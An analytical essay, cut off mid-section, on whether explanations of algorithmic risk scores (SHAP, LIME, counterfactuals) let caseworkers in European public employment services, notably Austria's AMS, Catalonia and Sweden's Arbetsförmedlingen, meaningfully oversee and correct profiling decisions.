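# Whether Explanations Let Caseworkers Meaningfully Oversee Algorithmic Risk Scores

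## How employment services score jobseekers and what the caseworker decides

A public employment service is the state agency where people register when they lose a job. It helps them look for work and assigns some of them to support programmes (job-search coaching, training or subsidised work). For about three decades, some of these agencies have used statistical models to help sort jobseekers. The model uses a jobseeker's records to produce a risk score, an estimate of how likely that person is to remain unemployed, or to find work, within a set period. The agency turns the score into a recommendation, and a caseworker, the official who meets the jobseeker, records the decision.

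Agencies usually stress that the model advises and the caseworker decides. Many also show the caseworker reasons for the score, in the belief that this lets them spot and correct mistakes. How far it does depends a good deal on what information the caseworker has and how much of the outcome they can change.

### Why agencies predict, and how else they could sort

Most of the models predict long-term unemployment, which normally means twelve months or more out of work. Long spells harm people's finances and health, and they cost health and welfare systems a lot (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023, *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*). If a prediction made at registration is good enough, an agency can offer early help to the people most likely to need it. The agency doesn't have enough places to offer everybody a course on the first day, and if it waits a year to see who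 is still out of work, the help comes too late to prevent long-term unemployment.

Even a perfect risk score does not settle who should get a place on a course. Many countries appear to give priority to people at high risk. An agency could instead favour the people whom a course would help most. These may be different people, because someone with a 90% risk of long-term unemployment may still have a 90% risk after the course. *From rules to forests* (Junquera and Kern, 2025), a study of the Catalan employment service, separates profiling, which estimates what will happen to someone without help, from targeting, which estimates what would happen after each available programme. Risk scores come from profiling. Whom to prioritise is a policy choice, and managers or politicians have usually made it before the caseworker meets anyone.

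Employment services can sort jobseekers by caseworker judgement, fixed rules or a statistical model. Caseworkers who rely on judgement each use their own criteria, which are mostly unwritten. Fixed rules are shared across the agency, and officials or politicians choose their weights. A statistical model is also shared across the agency, but its weights come from data on what happened to earlier jobseekers.

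Catalonia uses fixed rules to score and group jobseekers. Each person gets points for things such as work experience, skills and the unemployment rate in their occupation, which add up to an employability score between 0 and 139. A decision tree then puts them in one of 15 groups, each with its own kind of help. People set the weights by intuition. Junquera and Kern cite a 2017 evaluation which found that caseworkers changed the group by hand in 20% of cases. After the first one or two programmes, the rules no longer apply and caseworkers use their own judgement.

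### From registration to decision

Suppose that Maria, who is 51, loses her job in a shoe shop in Graz and registers with the AMS, Austria's public employment service. The AMS planned to introduce a statistical model nationwide in 2020, but the plan ended up in court. The company that built the model had published documentation, which is rare. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) used this documentation and the AMS's answers to official inquiries to work out how the system would run.

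Maria enters her details online, and the AMS adds her employment history from social-insurance records. As far as outsiders know, the AMS collects no data specifically for the model. The model uses her sex, age group, citizenship, education, any health impairment, any caring responsibilities (counted only for women), whether her occupation is in production or services, the state of the labour market around her local office, and a summary of her last four years of work. It doesn't include her motivation or the fact that a former colleague has tentatively promised her a job in the spring. Facts like these, which the caseworker may learn but the model lacks, are called private information.

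The model is a logistic regression. Each characteristic has a weight, the weights add up to a sum *s*, and the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) converts the sum into a probability. The weight of −0.14 for being female in the published example caused much of the public anger. If a man's sum gives him a probability of exactly 66%, a woman with an otherwise identical record gets a little under 63%.

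Maria gets two scores. The short-term score is her chance of at least three months' unsubsidised work within the next seven months, and the long-term score is her chance of at least six months' work within two years. The AMS uses thresholds to turn these scores into a recommendation: group A (high prospects) if the short-term score is above 66%, group C (low prospects) if the long-term score is below 25%, and group B otherwise. If Maria's short-term score is 58% and her long-term score is 70%, the recommendation is B.

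Under the AMS's plans, the caseworker then meets Maria and tells her which group she is in and the main factors that put her there. Maria mentions her former colleague. The caseworker can leave her in B or override the recommendation by recording a different decision, and should explain any override. The developer described the score as a "second opinion". The caseworker keeps final responsibility, and part of the job is to make up for what the model misses. The model runs again every three months for two years, and less often after that.

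The caseworker can move Maria to a different group, but has no say in where the thresholds are set or what each group receives.

### What the wrong group costs

In Austria, group B was to get most of the money, because the AMS argued that expensive programmes did little for the hiring chances of anyone else. People in group A would get less support because they would find work anyway. People in group C would also get less, and an outside organisation would look after them. If the caseworker believes Maria about the spring job and moves her up to A, she has a weaker claim to a training place. If the job then falls through, she could end up with neither the job nor the training.

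Someone whom the AMS wrongly puts in A spends months without help that might have worked. Being wrongly put in C is probably worse. It can happen on the first day of unemployment, and it marks the person as a poor prospect and steers them away from training. If they then fail to find work, the prediction looks correct, and their record goes into the data for the next version of the model. Allhutter and colleagues worry about this loop particularly for groups that employers already discriminate against. Someone who is put in B but didn't need the help may have to attend programmes to keep their benefits.

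It isn't entirely clear how the AMS arrived at the thresholds of 66% and 25%. The developer wrote that it had picked the values that best balanced the model's two kinds of error. The AMS later told Austria's equal-treatment ombud that it had set them so that errors would fall mainly in group B, where people keep their access to support. A difference of one percentage point can change a jobseeker's group, and so can turning 50, because the model's top age group starts at that age. The weight for being female can move a woman near the 66% threshold from A down to B, where she gets more help. If the long-term model has a similar weight, it can also move a woman near the 25% threshold from B to C, where she gets less.

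### How often the models are wrong

Most agencies use a simpler scheme than Austria's. Their models flag some people as high-risk and leave the rest unflagged. A false positive is someone the model flags but whose unemployment ends within a year. A false negative is someone it doesn't flag who is still unemployed a year later. Accuracy is the share of all cases the model classifies correctly.

Junquera and Kern trained four models on Catalan records from 2017 to 2020 and tested them on unemployment spells that began in 2022. About 17% of those spells lasted a year or more. The table shows how their random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, would classify 1,000 such spells at two thresholds. The counts are calculated from the study's sample sizes and error rates.

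| Per 1,000 spells of unemployment | Wide threshold | Narrow threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, lasted a year or more (true positive) | 132 | 54 |
| Flagged, ended sooner (false positive) | 369 | 58 |
| Not flagged, lasted a year or more (false negative) | 34 | 112 |
| Not flagged, ended sooner (true negative) | 465 | 776 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 83% |

The wide threshold gives equal weight to flagging long unemployment spells and not flagging short ones, the same rule the Austrian developer described. The narrow threshold flags only scores that would have fallen in the top tenth in earlier data, as an agency with a fixed budget might. The model catches about four in five long spells with the wide threshold, but nearly three-quarters of the people it flags do not have one. About half the flags are correct with the narrow threshold, but the model misses two-thirds of the long spells.

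Accuracy rises from 60% to 83% between the columns, although the model is the same. Accuracy is a poor guide here because an agency that flagged nobody would be right in 834 cases out of 1,000. The threshold also changes which mistakes a careful caseworker should look for. Most mistakes in the first office involve flagging people who don't need to be on the list, while most in the second involve leaving out people who do. A caseworker who examines only the flagged cases will never see the people left out.

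A fairer measure of the model, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is how often it gives a randomly chosen long spell a higher risk than a randomly chosen short one. The random forest does this 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a smaller set of 11,082 spells, where Junquera and Kern could compare it directly with the Catalan rules, the random forest reached 73.5% and the rules 59.3%. This is a real improvement, but the model is still far from reliably predicting what will happen to a particular person.

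The percentages were less reliable than the ranking. Across all the 2022 spells, the random forest predicted nearly twice as much long-term unemployment as occurred. The pandemic is a likely reason, since the training data included 2020, when a third of new spells became long-term. On the smaller set, the percentages were much more accurate. Such errors matter most where an agency sets its threshold at a fixed percentage, as in Austria, because when all scores are too high or too low, some people cross the threshold without any change in their circumstances.

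Using German records, Bach and colleagues built several models with comparable overall performance and found large differences in which jobseekers the models classified as high-risk. Whether a person is flagged therefore depends partly on which of several comparable models a developer chooses.

According to the same study, reported accuracy for national systems ranges from 60% to 86%, but ranking the systems by these figures would mean little. Some countries predict long-term unemployment and others predict a return to work. Allhutter and colleagues also suspect that the Austrian figure in one international comparison may be precision (the share of people placed in a group who belong there) rather than accuracy. There is firmer evidence that statistical models predict long-term unemployment considerably better than unaided caseworkers do, from studies that both Bach and colleagues and Junquera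 and Kern cite.

### Who uses these tools, and for what

It is hard to say which countries are running such models in 2026. Bach and colleagues list twelve that had evaluated, tested or used one by 2023: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United States. Some of the evidence behind that list dates from the early 2000s, and a country that evaluated a model may not have put it into use. Bach and colleagues count Poland's profiles as statistical, while Junquera and Kern classify them as fixed rules. Junquera and Kern name Belgium, France, New Zealand and Portugal as countries that were testing or already using machine learning in 2025. Germany makes very little use of statistical profiling. Employment services usually use these models to decide who gets help, and how much.

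France's national employment service, France Travail, is also testing a model for choosing which jobseekers to check for breaches of their duty to look for work, according to an internal document revealed in July 2026 by a digital-rights group and Radio France's investigations unit. The service trained the model on 60,000 past checks that staff had labelled "suspect" or "not suspect", according to Jonniaux (2026) in *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs*. The model uses 26 variables, including education, time since registration and earlier breaches. The trial covers people who left their last job by mutual agreement with the employer, and has included 7,000 files so far, according to Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* (2026). France Travail wants to extend the model to other groups and send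 its inspectors a list of names every month.

Olcina (2026) points out in *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour choisir les demandeurs d'emploi à contrôler* that the French model imposes no sanctions itself, though a check can end with the loss of benefits. Its mistakes are also harder to find than those of a model that predicts unemployment, because anyone with the records can verify whether a spell of unemployment lasted a year. The French model learns from inspectors' past conclusions, so if they were too hard on some kinds of jobseeker, it will tend to repeat the error, and testing it against those conclusions won't reveal the problem.

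The number of checks rose from 200,000 in 2017 to 944,000 in 2025, and the target for 2027 is 1.5 million. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026) quotes a second internal document, in which France Travail plans to reach that target without extra staff, partly by having generative AI read each file and write a summary that flags points for the inspector. La Quadrature du Net, which is campaigning to stop the project, expects that inspectors will end up only approving sanctions.

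## What meaningful oversight is, and the argument that explanations provide it

Having a human make the final decision is weak evidence that anyone is checking the model. An inspector who approves every sanction a system suggests still formally makes the decision, as does a caseworker who accepts every risk score.

Oversight of a single score is meaningful if the caseworker can tell when the score is wrong, is willing and able to depart from it when it is, and makes better decisions as a result. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, uses much the same standard: EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reserves "meaningful" for active involvement that improves decisions, as opposed to a formality. (Regulators also have legal tests, such as those the Dutch data protection authority discusses in AP's *Meaningful Human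 Intervention* (2025).)

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list four things a person needs to oversee a system effectively: causal power (they can change what happens), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation and their options), self-control (they are alert and free enough to follow through on a choice) and fitting intentions (they want to do what the role calls for). All of these come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Meaningful oversight should also have to improve decisions, because a caseworker can feel well informed and be mistaken.

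A single jobseeker's score is wrong if the information available at the time, including the caseworker's private information, supports an estimate that would lead to a different recommendation. Maria's short-term score was 58%. If she doesn't find work, the score may still have been fine, since it implied that 42 in 100 people like her wouldn't. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of two loan applicants with identical files and identical predictions, one of whom repays while the other defaults. It would be odd to tell the bank that it should have trusted the prediction in one case and not in the other. Over many jobseekers, good and bad luck roughly cancel, so later outcomes are a fair way to compare methods of deciding.

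### Presence, blame and checks on the whole system

A person can have a formal role in a decision process without overseeing it. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system called Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. According to EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many passed them on without checking them properly, partly because their targets rewarded the number issued. Sterz and colleagues also rule out oversight by someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. In an employment office, an equivalent would be a form for caseworkers' objections that nobody reads.

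Being answerable afterwards is different again. A caseworker whose name is on the file may have to justify the decision to a manager or a court, whether or not they had any real chance of getting it right. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. People seem to feel this themselves. In the drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. An agency that makes caseworkers answer for scores they can't assess has someone to blame, and that may be its only aim. Conversely, a caseworker with all the knowledge and power they need may be fully responsible and still not bother to check.

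Oversight can also apply to the system as a whole. Using employment services as their example, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, separate the caseworker, who decides about one jobseeker at a time, from the politicians and managers who choose the algorithm and its aims. Each side can see errors that the other can't. Caseworkers could not have noticed from individual files that the Catalan model's percentages were too high, because that takes outcomes for thousands of people. Managers at head office, in turn, will not hear about a detail of a single case, such as Maria's former colleague.

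### The argument in five premises

Explanations of individual scores are supposed to help with the caseworker's part. Sterz and colleagues mention explainability as one measure that could arguably improve epistemic access. It takes several more steps to get from there to meaningful oversight:

1. The explanation correctly reports what produced the recommendation.
2. It helps the caseworker tell wrong scores from right ones.
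3. The caseworker is willing to act on that.
4. The caseworker has the power and the time to act on it.
5. The resulting overrides improve decisions.

Suppose Maria's social-insurance record is missing two of her years in the shoe shop, and the screen gives "little recent employment" as the main reason for her score. If that really is what lowered the score, a caseworker who has just heard about the shoe shop can see that something is wrong. Suppose the caseworker also cares enough to pursue it, has ten minutes before the next appointment, and is allowed to change Maria's group. All five premises then hold, and the explanation helps the caseworker move Maria to a group that fits her better, as the agency hoped.

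If premise 1 fails, the caseworker checks the wrong factor. The screen might point to Maria's work history when her score depended mostly on her age. The caseworker then confirms the work history and approves a score they would otherwise have questioned.

If premise 2 fails, the caseworker understands the score better and still can't tell whether it is wrong. EDPS lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a flawed assumption, because explanations tend to clarify how a system handles routine cases and may reveal nothing about the unusual ones it isn't equipped to handle. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more theoretical reason for doubt. An explanation derived from the jobseeker's data and the recommendation adds no new information, so it would never change the decision of an ideal reasoner who already sees both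 and knows how they relate to outcomes. Real caseworkers aren't ideal reasoners, and an explanation may help them by directing their attention to the right line of the file. Whether it does is a question about human psychology that takes experiments to answer.

If premise 3 or 4 fails, the caseworker sees the mistake but the score stands, so the explanation makes no difference to the jobseeker. If premise 5 fails, caseworkers override scores, but jobseekers overall are no better off, or are worse off.

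If any premise is false, the argument fails, but there may still be oversight. Maria's caseworker could learn about the spring job by asking about her plans, and so oversee the score without help from an explanation.

### What an override rate hides

The override rate, the share of recommendations that caseworkers change, does not on its own prove human control, though it is the obvious evidence for it. For example, two caseworkers might each handle the same 1,000 recommendations on whether to offer early help, 700 of which are right, and each override 130.

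| | Overrides at random | Overrides well |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 130 | 130 |
| Errors fixed | 39 | 90 |
| Right answers spoiled | 91 | 40 |
| Right decisions in the end | 648 | 750 |

Since 30% of the recommendations are wrong, 130 random overrides should hit about 39 wrong ones and 91 right ones, which leaves 700 − 91 + 39 = 648 correct decisions. The other caseworker finishes with 700 − 40 + 90 = 750. Both override 13% of the recommendations, but the total could be anywhere from 570 to 830 depending on which 130 cases a caseworker picks. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar example and proves that if a model is right more than half the time, people who can't tell its good advice from its bad should expect to lower accuracy by overriding it, and to lower it further the more they override. So if premises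 3 and 4 hold but premise 2 doesn't, the result is worse than no oversight.

Overrides increase the number of right decisions only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. Let *w* be the number of overridden recommendations that were wrong and *r* the number that were right. Each of the *w* adds a right decision and each of the *r* removes one, so the final number of right decisions is 700 + *w* − *r*, which is more than 700 only if *w* is larger than *r*. The rule is the same for any model, but it is harder to satisfy when the model is more accurate. Random overrides would hit a wrong recommendation 30% of the time here, but only 10% of the time with a model that is 90% accurate.

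People can spot a model's errors at a rate better than chance and still make decisions worse by overriding it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice. About a third of those overrides were of wrong advice, compared with the quarter expected by chance, so participants had some ability to spot errors. But their decisions were right only about 64% of the time, 11 points below the AI alone. These were ordinary car buyers who saw the same photographs and specifications as the model. A caseworker with information the model lacks has a better chance of improving on its advice.

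Explanations can raise people's accuracy without helping them catch a model's errors. In the same experiment, written explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points, but the participants who saw them caught no more of the bad advice (38%, compared with 40% without explanations). They did better because they agreed more often with a model that was usually right.

The ideal is what researchers call appropriate reliance, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues describe in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* as accepting recommendations that are right and overriding those that are wrong. Someone who always follows a very accurate system may do well but is only complying with it, a distinction that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also draws. Guo and colleagues object that the usual definition doesn't separate how often people side with the AI when they disagree with it from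 how well they choose when to do so. This can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same team. If the team does worse than the AI alone, it seems to trust the AI too little, but a count of its individual mistakes may suggest that it trusts the AI too much. The two caseworkers in the table differ only in how well they choose when to side with the AI.

The more-than-half rule also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which is rarely true in an employment service. With the wide threshold, 369 of the Catalan model's 501 flags would be wrong. A caseworker who overrode all 501 flags would be correcting an error 74% of the time and would easily pass the test, but nobody would get any help. Suppose instead that missing someone who goes on to be long-term unemployed is three times as bad as helping someone who didn't need it. Overrides that take help away then do more good than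 harm only if more than three-quarters of them correct an error, so this caseworker would narrowly fail. For overrides that grant help, the share need only be more than a quarter. In general, if fixing an error does *b* units of good and spoiling a right answer does *c* units of harm, the share of overrides that fix an error must exceed *c* / (*b* + *c*).

### Some awkward cases

A caseworker might check every file properly and never override a score. If the model is right 70% of the time, it has about a 3% chance of being right ten times in a row, so if the caseworker has agreed with it on a few hundred files, the checking can't be catching much. Agreement over a single morning is too little evidence to judge by. The caseworker's response to a wrong score matters most, and an agency could test it by slipping in files with known errors. The caseworker might also agree every time because they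 have concluded that the model is better at this than they are. If it is, Fok and Weld would call the reliance appropriate, since their preferred definition says people should defer to whichever party they can expect to do better. That is a sensible way to use a tool, but the caseworker isn't overseeing the individual score.

Instead of overriding the score, Maria's caseworker could add the missing years to her record and run the model again. If the new score puts her in a different group and the caseworker accepts it, the agency's statistics would show no override, even though the caseworker spotted a wrong score and improved the decision. This is meaningful oversight, and it may be the kind that explanations are best suited to support, because a caseworker can check "little recent employment" against the facts. It requires access to the record and a way to rerun the model, which the power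 to change someone's group doesn't automatically include.

Overrides made out of kindness are harder to judge. Suppose a caseworker moves a man from group C to group B because he has been through a bad divorce and could use some encouragement, but doesn't doubt that his prospects are as poor as the model predicts. The caseworker has used real power for a decent motive, but hasn't overseen the score, because they believe it is right. Their disagreement is with the agency's policy of spending less on people with low prospects. They may well have a point, but places are limited, and somebody they never meet may lose one. It would be different if the divorce explained a gap in his work history that is unlikely to recur, because then the caseworker would know something about his prospects that the model doesn't.

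Tschiatschek and colleagues worry about overrides of this sort. An explanation of a prediction doesn't tell caseworkers what the agency's goals are, and those who follow their own values can work against those goals without meaning to. The researchers trained models with quite different priorities on house-price data, a stand-in for jobseeker records, and found that the models' decisions differed in no more than 1% of cases. A caseworker who changes one decision in a hundred could, in effect, be replacing the agency's policy with a different one. In another test, correcting decisions to match the true outcomes made them more accurate but less fair by the measures built into the model. Whether an override improves a decision, as premise 5 requires, depends partly on the agency's goals.

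### If accuracy isn't the point

Some people would reject a test based on whether oversight improves decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, lists several roles for a human in the loop besides catching errors, including giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the people concerned, bearing responsibility and signalling that some kind of regulation has taken place. Davidovic's *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* likewise notes that people value human control for dignity and responsibility as well as safety.

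Maria may want somebody to listen to her before the agency decides what her prospects are, and to give her a reason she can dispute. She may also want a particular person to be accountable for the decision. She could reasonably want all this even if the model is right about her and caseworkers on average do no better than the score.

This is a good reason to keep caseworkers, and it doesn't depend on premises 2 and 5. A conversation can be respectful even if the caseworker can't spot a wrong score and no decision improves. But the objection doesn't remove the need for premises 1, 3 and 4. Giving Maria a reason that had nothing to do with her score doesn't respect her. If the caseworker is unwilling to change anything, or lacks the power or time to do so, the hearing is for show and the caseworker has little to answer for.

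Overrides may also harm jobseekers. The caseworker who overrides at random might listen very well, but 52 more jobseekers in every 1,000 get the wrong decision. They could fairly ask why they couldn't have had the conversation without the override. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further and concludes that the right to a human decision in EU data protection law has failed on both accuracy and dignity, and that the law should find ways to foster human agency other than putting a human in the loop.

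Agencies make the accuracy claim themselves. Austria's AMS wanted its caseworkers to make up for what the model misses, and explanations can equip them to do that only if all five premises hold.

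## What an explanation of a score says and leaves out

Premise 1 is that the explanation correctly reports what produced the recommendation. An agency can fail to satisfy it by showing a caseworker a list of factors that is right about the score but misleading about the recommendation. This can happen even though the premise looks like the easiest of the five to satisfy, since the agency can run the model as often as it likes and so should be able to report how a score came about.

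### The score, the decision and the jobseeker

Maria and her caseworker might want three different explanations. The first is why the model gave her a short-term score of 58%. The second is why she is in group B, which depends on both the score and the AMS's threshold of 66%. If the threshold were 55%, the same record would put her in group A. The third is why a 51-year-old shop assistant in Graz would have trouble finding work. Local employers may prefer younger staff, or shoe shops may be closing. The model can't show whether either is the reason, because it contains only a pattern in what happened to earlier jobseekers with similar records.

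An explanation can be accurate about one of these and wrong about another. Premise 1 is about the recommendation, so it requires an accurate account of the decision, including the thresholds. The standard technical methods explain only the score.

### How SHAP and LIME work

Both methods produce feature attributions, which are lists of the inputs that moved a score most. SHAP's calculation comes from cooperative game theory, as *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) describes. SHAP treats the inputs as players who have earned a payoff together and gives each a share according to how much it adds.

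Suppose a model's average risk of long-term unemployment, across all jobseekers, is 30%. Given only one man's age, its estimate for him is 45%. Given only how long he has been out of work, it is 40%, and given both it is 70%. SHAP has to divide the 40 points between 30% and 70%. How much each input adds depends on which one comes first:

| | Age adds | Time out of work adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 45 − 30 = 15 | 70 − 45 = 25 |
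| Time out of work first | 70 − 40 = 30 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Average (the SHAP share) | 22.5 | 17.5 |

The shares always add up to the difference between the average score and the person's score, which is 40 points here. With more inputs, SHAP averages each input's effect over every possible order of the inputs. A model with 26 inputs has about 67 million combinations of known and unknown inputs, so the software uses shortcuts, some exact and some approximate.

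An input's share can differ from the amount by which the score would fall without that input. Suppose the agency flags anyone above 50%, and the caseworker discovers that the records are wrong about how long the man has been out of work. Subtracting that input's share of 17.5 points from his score of 70% leaves 52.5%, which is still above the threshold. But the model's estimate without that input is 45%, so he would not be flagged. The two results differ because 15 of the 40 points come from the combination of being older and having been out of work for a while. SHAP splits those 15 points equally between the two inputs, but the score loses all 15 if either is removed.

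To explain one person's score, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of that person's record, runs the model on each, and fits a much simpler model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The simpler model's weights are the explanation. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) gives an example in which a model predicts a 20% chance of finding a job, and LIME assigns +0.4% to age and −0.3% to education.

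The simple model resembles the real one only near the case being explained, and someone has to choose how near. Suppose the real model ignores age below 50 and adds ten points of risk at 50. For a man of 47, altered copies of his record with ages from 45 to 49 would show that age makes no difference, while copies with ages from 37 to 57 would show that it matters a good deal. Both results are correct, so how prominently age appears on the caseworker's screen would depend on the range chosen.

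### How feature attributions mislead

Inputs that carry similar information share credit for the score. Suppose the developer of the first model adds the year the man left school, which carries almost the same information as his age, and the predictions don't change. If either input is as informative as both together, SHAP now gives age 10 points, school-leaving year 10 and time out of work 20. Time out of work has moved from second place to first, although the man and his score are the same as before. Wan and colleagues worry about how this affects characteristics that discrimination law protects. Several inputs that depend on sex, such as working hours and occupation, can push sex itself down the list. A low place for sex is therefore poor evidence that the model treats men and women alike.

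The SHAP baseline is also hard to picture. If half of all jobseekers have a risk of 10% and the other half a risk of 50%, the baseline is the average, 30%, which is not the risk of any actual jobseeker. A caseworker whose clients mostly have a risk of 50% may take "raises the risk" next to a factor to mean higher than usual for this office, when it means higher than the average across the whole dataset.

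The explanation also depends on the method used to produce it, and even a single method can give varying results. Berman cites research by Amparore and colleagues showing that LIME can produce different explanations for the same prediction, and a study by Krishna and colleagues in which methods of this kind often identified different factors as most important. Some variation is reasonable, since SHAP and LIME measure somewhat different things. But the caseworker normally sees a single list and has no way of knowing that another method would have put other factors at the top.

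Even a perfect list is easy to misread as a description of the world rather than of the model. Wan and colleagues, who showed SHAP lists to caseworkers in a field experiment, use the example of an age group labelled "56+". Its appearance as a reason for a high risk means only that this input raised the model's output. People naturally take it to mean that being over 56 keeps someone out of work. The list is no evidence for that, though it may be true. Age could be standing in for something the model doesn't record, such as out-of-date qualifications. A caseworker who treats age as the cause has no reason to ask about qualifications, and so may not learn that a 58-year-old client retrained last year.

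### Sweden's list of factors

Berman's study of the Swedish employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, offers a rare chance to compare an explanation with the system behind it. In 2020 the service launched Prepare and Match, a support programme delivered by private providers for people who are neither very close to finding work nor very far from it. A statistical tool recommends who should get a place. Berman used official reports and emails with the agency to reconstruct how the tool's first version worked, which was in use until April 2023.

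The model was a neural network, which has so many interacting parts that even its developers can't easily follow how it reaches a particular result. It had 26 inputs, including age, sex, education and earlier unemployment, and it also drew on data about the jobseeker's postal area, such as local income and unemployment. The agency trained it on 1.1 million profiles collected over ten years, each a snapshot of one jobseeker at one moment. The network estimated the probability that a jobseeker would later be in each of 14 situations. The tool added the probabilities for two of these, permanent work and fixed-term or part-time work within six months, and called the total the job chance.

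A separate set of rules combined the job chance with how long the person had already been unemployed, and used thresholds to sort people into three groups: too near to the job market, suitable for the programme, or too far from the job market. If two people had the same job chance, the rules treated the one who had been unemployed longer as further from the job market.

The caseworker saw a ranked list of ten factors with the recommendation. The jobseeker could see four, in a letter the system generated from a template. One letter listed the main factors as unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time. People the agency turned down got a written statement only if they asked.

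The agency put time unemployed first on every list, and LIME ranked the other three factors. But the letter introduced all four with the words "in your case", which was untrue of the first. Time unemployed often didn't belong at the top either, because the thresholds changed less with each further month of unemployment. For somebody who had been out of work for years, the job chance probably mattered more.

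The letter misrepresented the other factors in a different way. LIME ranked them by their effect on the job chance, but the letter presented them as reasons for the decision. Berman imagines a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has a job chance of 40%. The outcome is "too near to the job market", so he gets no place on the programme. His age lowers his job chance considerably and so counts against this outcome. He is "too near" only because he lost his job so recently. But because age has a large effect, LIME puts it high on the list, and the letter names it among the factors behind the assessment. A reader would conclude that being 50 helped make him look employable.

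The list could not show such a distinction, because it gave neither the factors' values nor the direction of their effects. "City of residence" might have raised the job chance or lowered it. Leaving out these details can hide errors that a caseworker is well placed to catch, such as the two years missing from Maria's record. A Swedish list would have given "unemployment history" instead of "little recent employment", and that entry would look the same whether the record was right or wrong. In interviews that Berman cites, caseworkers complained that they couldn't really work out what had been decisive when somebody was turned down.

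The letter also left out the thresholds, which the agency adjusted from time to time, partly to keep the number of participants within its budget. A jobseeker could therefore be judged "too far away from the job market" because of the agency's finances as well as her prospects. If she was refused just after the agency tightened the thresholds, she might have received an offer a few days earlier, but the letter would still attribute the refusal to factors such as her city and working hours.

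Berman compares this with an example letter from Sweden's Social Insurance Agency. In it, the agency tells a person on disability compensation that they have worked 24 hours a week since January, that half compensation requires their ability to work to be reduced by at least half, and that they will therefore get no more than a quarter. The recipient can object that they worked only 18 hours, or that the work has since made them ill, whereas the Swedish jobseeker had nothing as specific to dispute.

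On this evidence, premise 1 was false of Sweden's first system. Berman analysed the design and did not count misleading lists in real cases, so his analysis doesn't show how often the list misled anyone. Some of the 26 inputs must regularly count against the outcome, but they will not always be strong enough to make the top four. He also calls LIME "fundamentally unreliable", which goes further than the studies he cites, since a method can reorder the minor factors from one run to the next and still find the biggest one every time. The faults in the template are better established, and the agency could have fixed most of them without changing the neural network.

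However, some of the fixes would have given the caseworker less information. Berman drafted a more accurate letter that mentions the statistical tool, the three categories and the agency's "current enrolment criteria". It drops the factors because he did not think any list from LIME was trustworthy enough to send, so it would not help a caseworker find a mistake in Maria's record.

Managers may not have been well placed to notice these problems. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (De Fine Licht, Berman and Carlsson, 2024) found that the agency's management lacked a thorough technical understanding of the model.

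### Sweden's model since 2023

The agency replaced the neural network in April 2023, after several reviews had criticised the tool. According to a report to the government by Arbetsförmedlingen (2023), the new model estimates a person's job chance as it would be without any support programmes, and time registered as unemployed is now one of its inputs. In Helgesson (2024), in *SPES's Job Seeker Profiling*, an analyst at the agency describes it as a survival model, which divides the time since registration into intervals and estimates the chance of finding work in each. He puts its accuracy at 76%, against 68% for its predecessor. (Only 29% of the people in his test found work, so a model that called everybody far from the job market would have scored 71%.)

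The model now includes time registered, which removes one of the faults that Berman found. The recommendation follows from a single job chance and a set of referral limits, so a low job chance and a short spell of unemployment can no longer have opposing effects on the decision outside the model. The caseworker still sees a yes or no with the most important factors behind it. Helgesson doesn't explain how the agency calculates these factors, so it isn't clear whether the agency still uses LIME.

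A list of influential factors also suits this programme badly, whatever method produces it. A jobseeker can get a place only if her chance of finding work falls between two limits. If her education raises that chance and her age lowers it, either factor alone might have put her out of range, and she qualifies because they roughly cancel out. The only good explanation is where her chance lies relative to those limits.

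The Swedish Public Employment Service's public explanation, *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* (undated), doesn't give those limits. It names the three outcomes and lists 16 kinds of data, without weights or directions. *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, apparently an older version, had a longer list that included the jobseeker's postcode. The 2023 model seems to have stayed in use, since the agency's *Betygsmodellen i Rusta och matcha* (2025), which describes how it rates providers, refers to it as the model behind the current tool. The programme was still running in 2026, and the agency's *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna* describes improvements planned for that year. Sweden has changed its model, but there is no sign that it has added values, directions or thresholds to its explanations.

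### Counterfactuals and what-if tools

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change, for example "with a vocational qualification, you would have been suitable for the programme". It has two advantages over a list of factors. It explains the decision, so it automatically takes the thresholds into account. It also requires only running the model on altered records, so an agency can produce one for a neural network without understanding how the network works.

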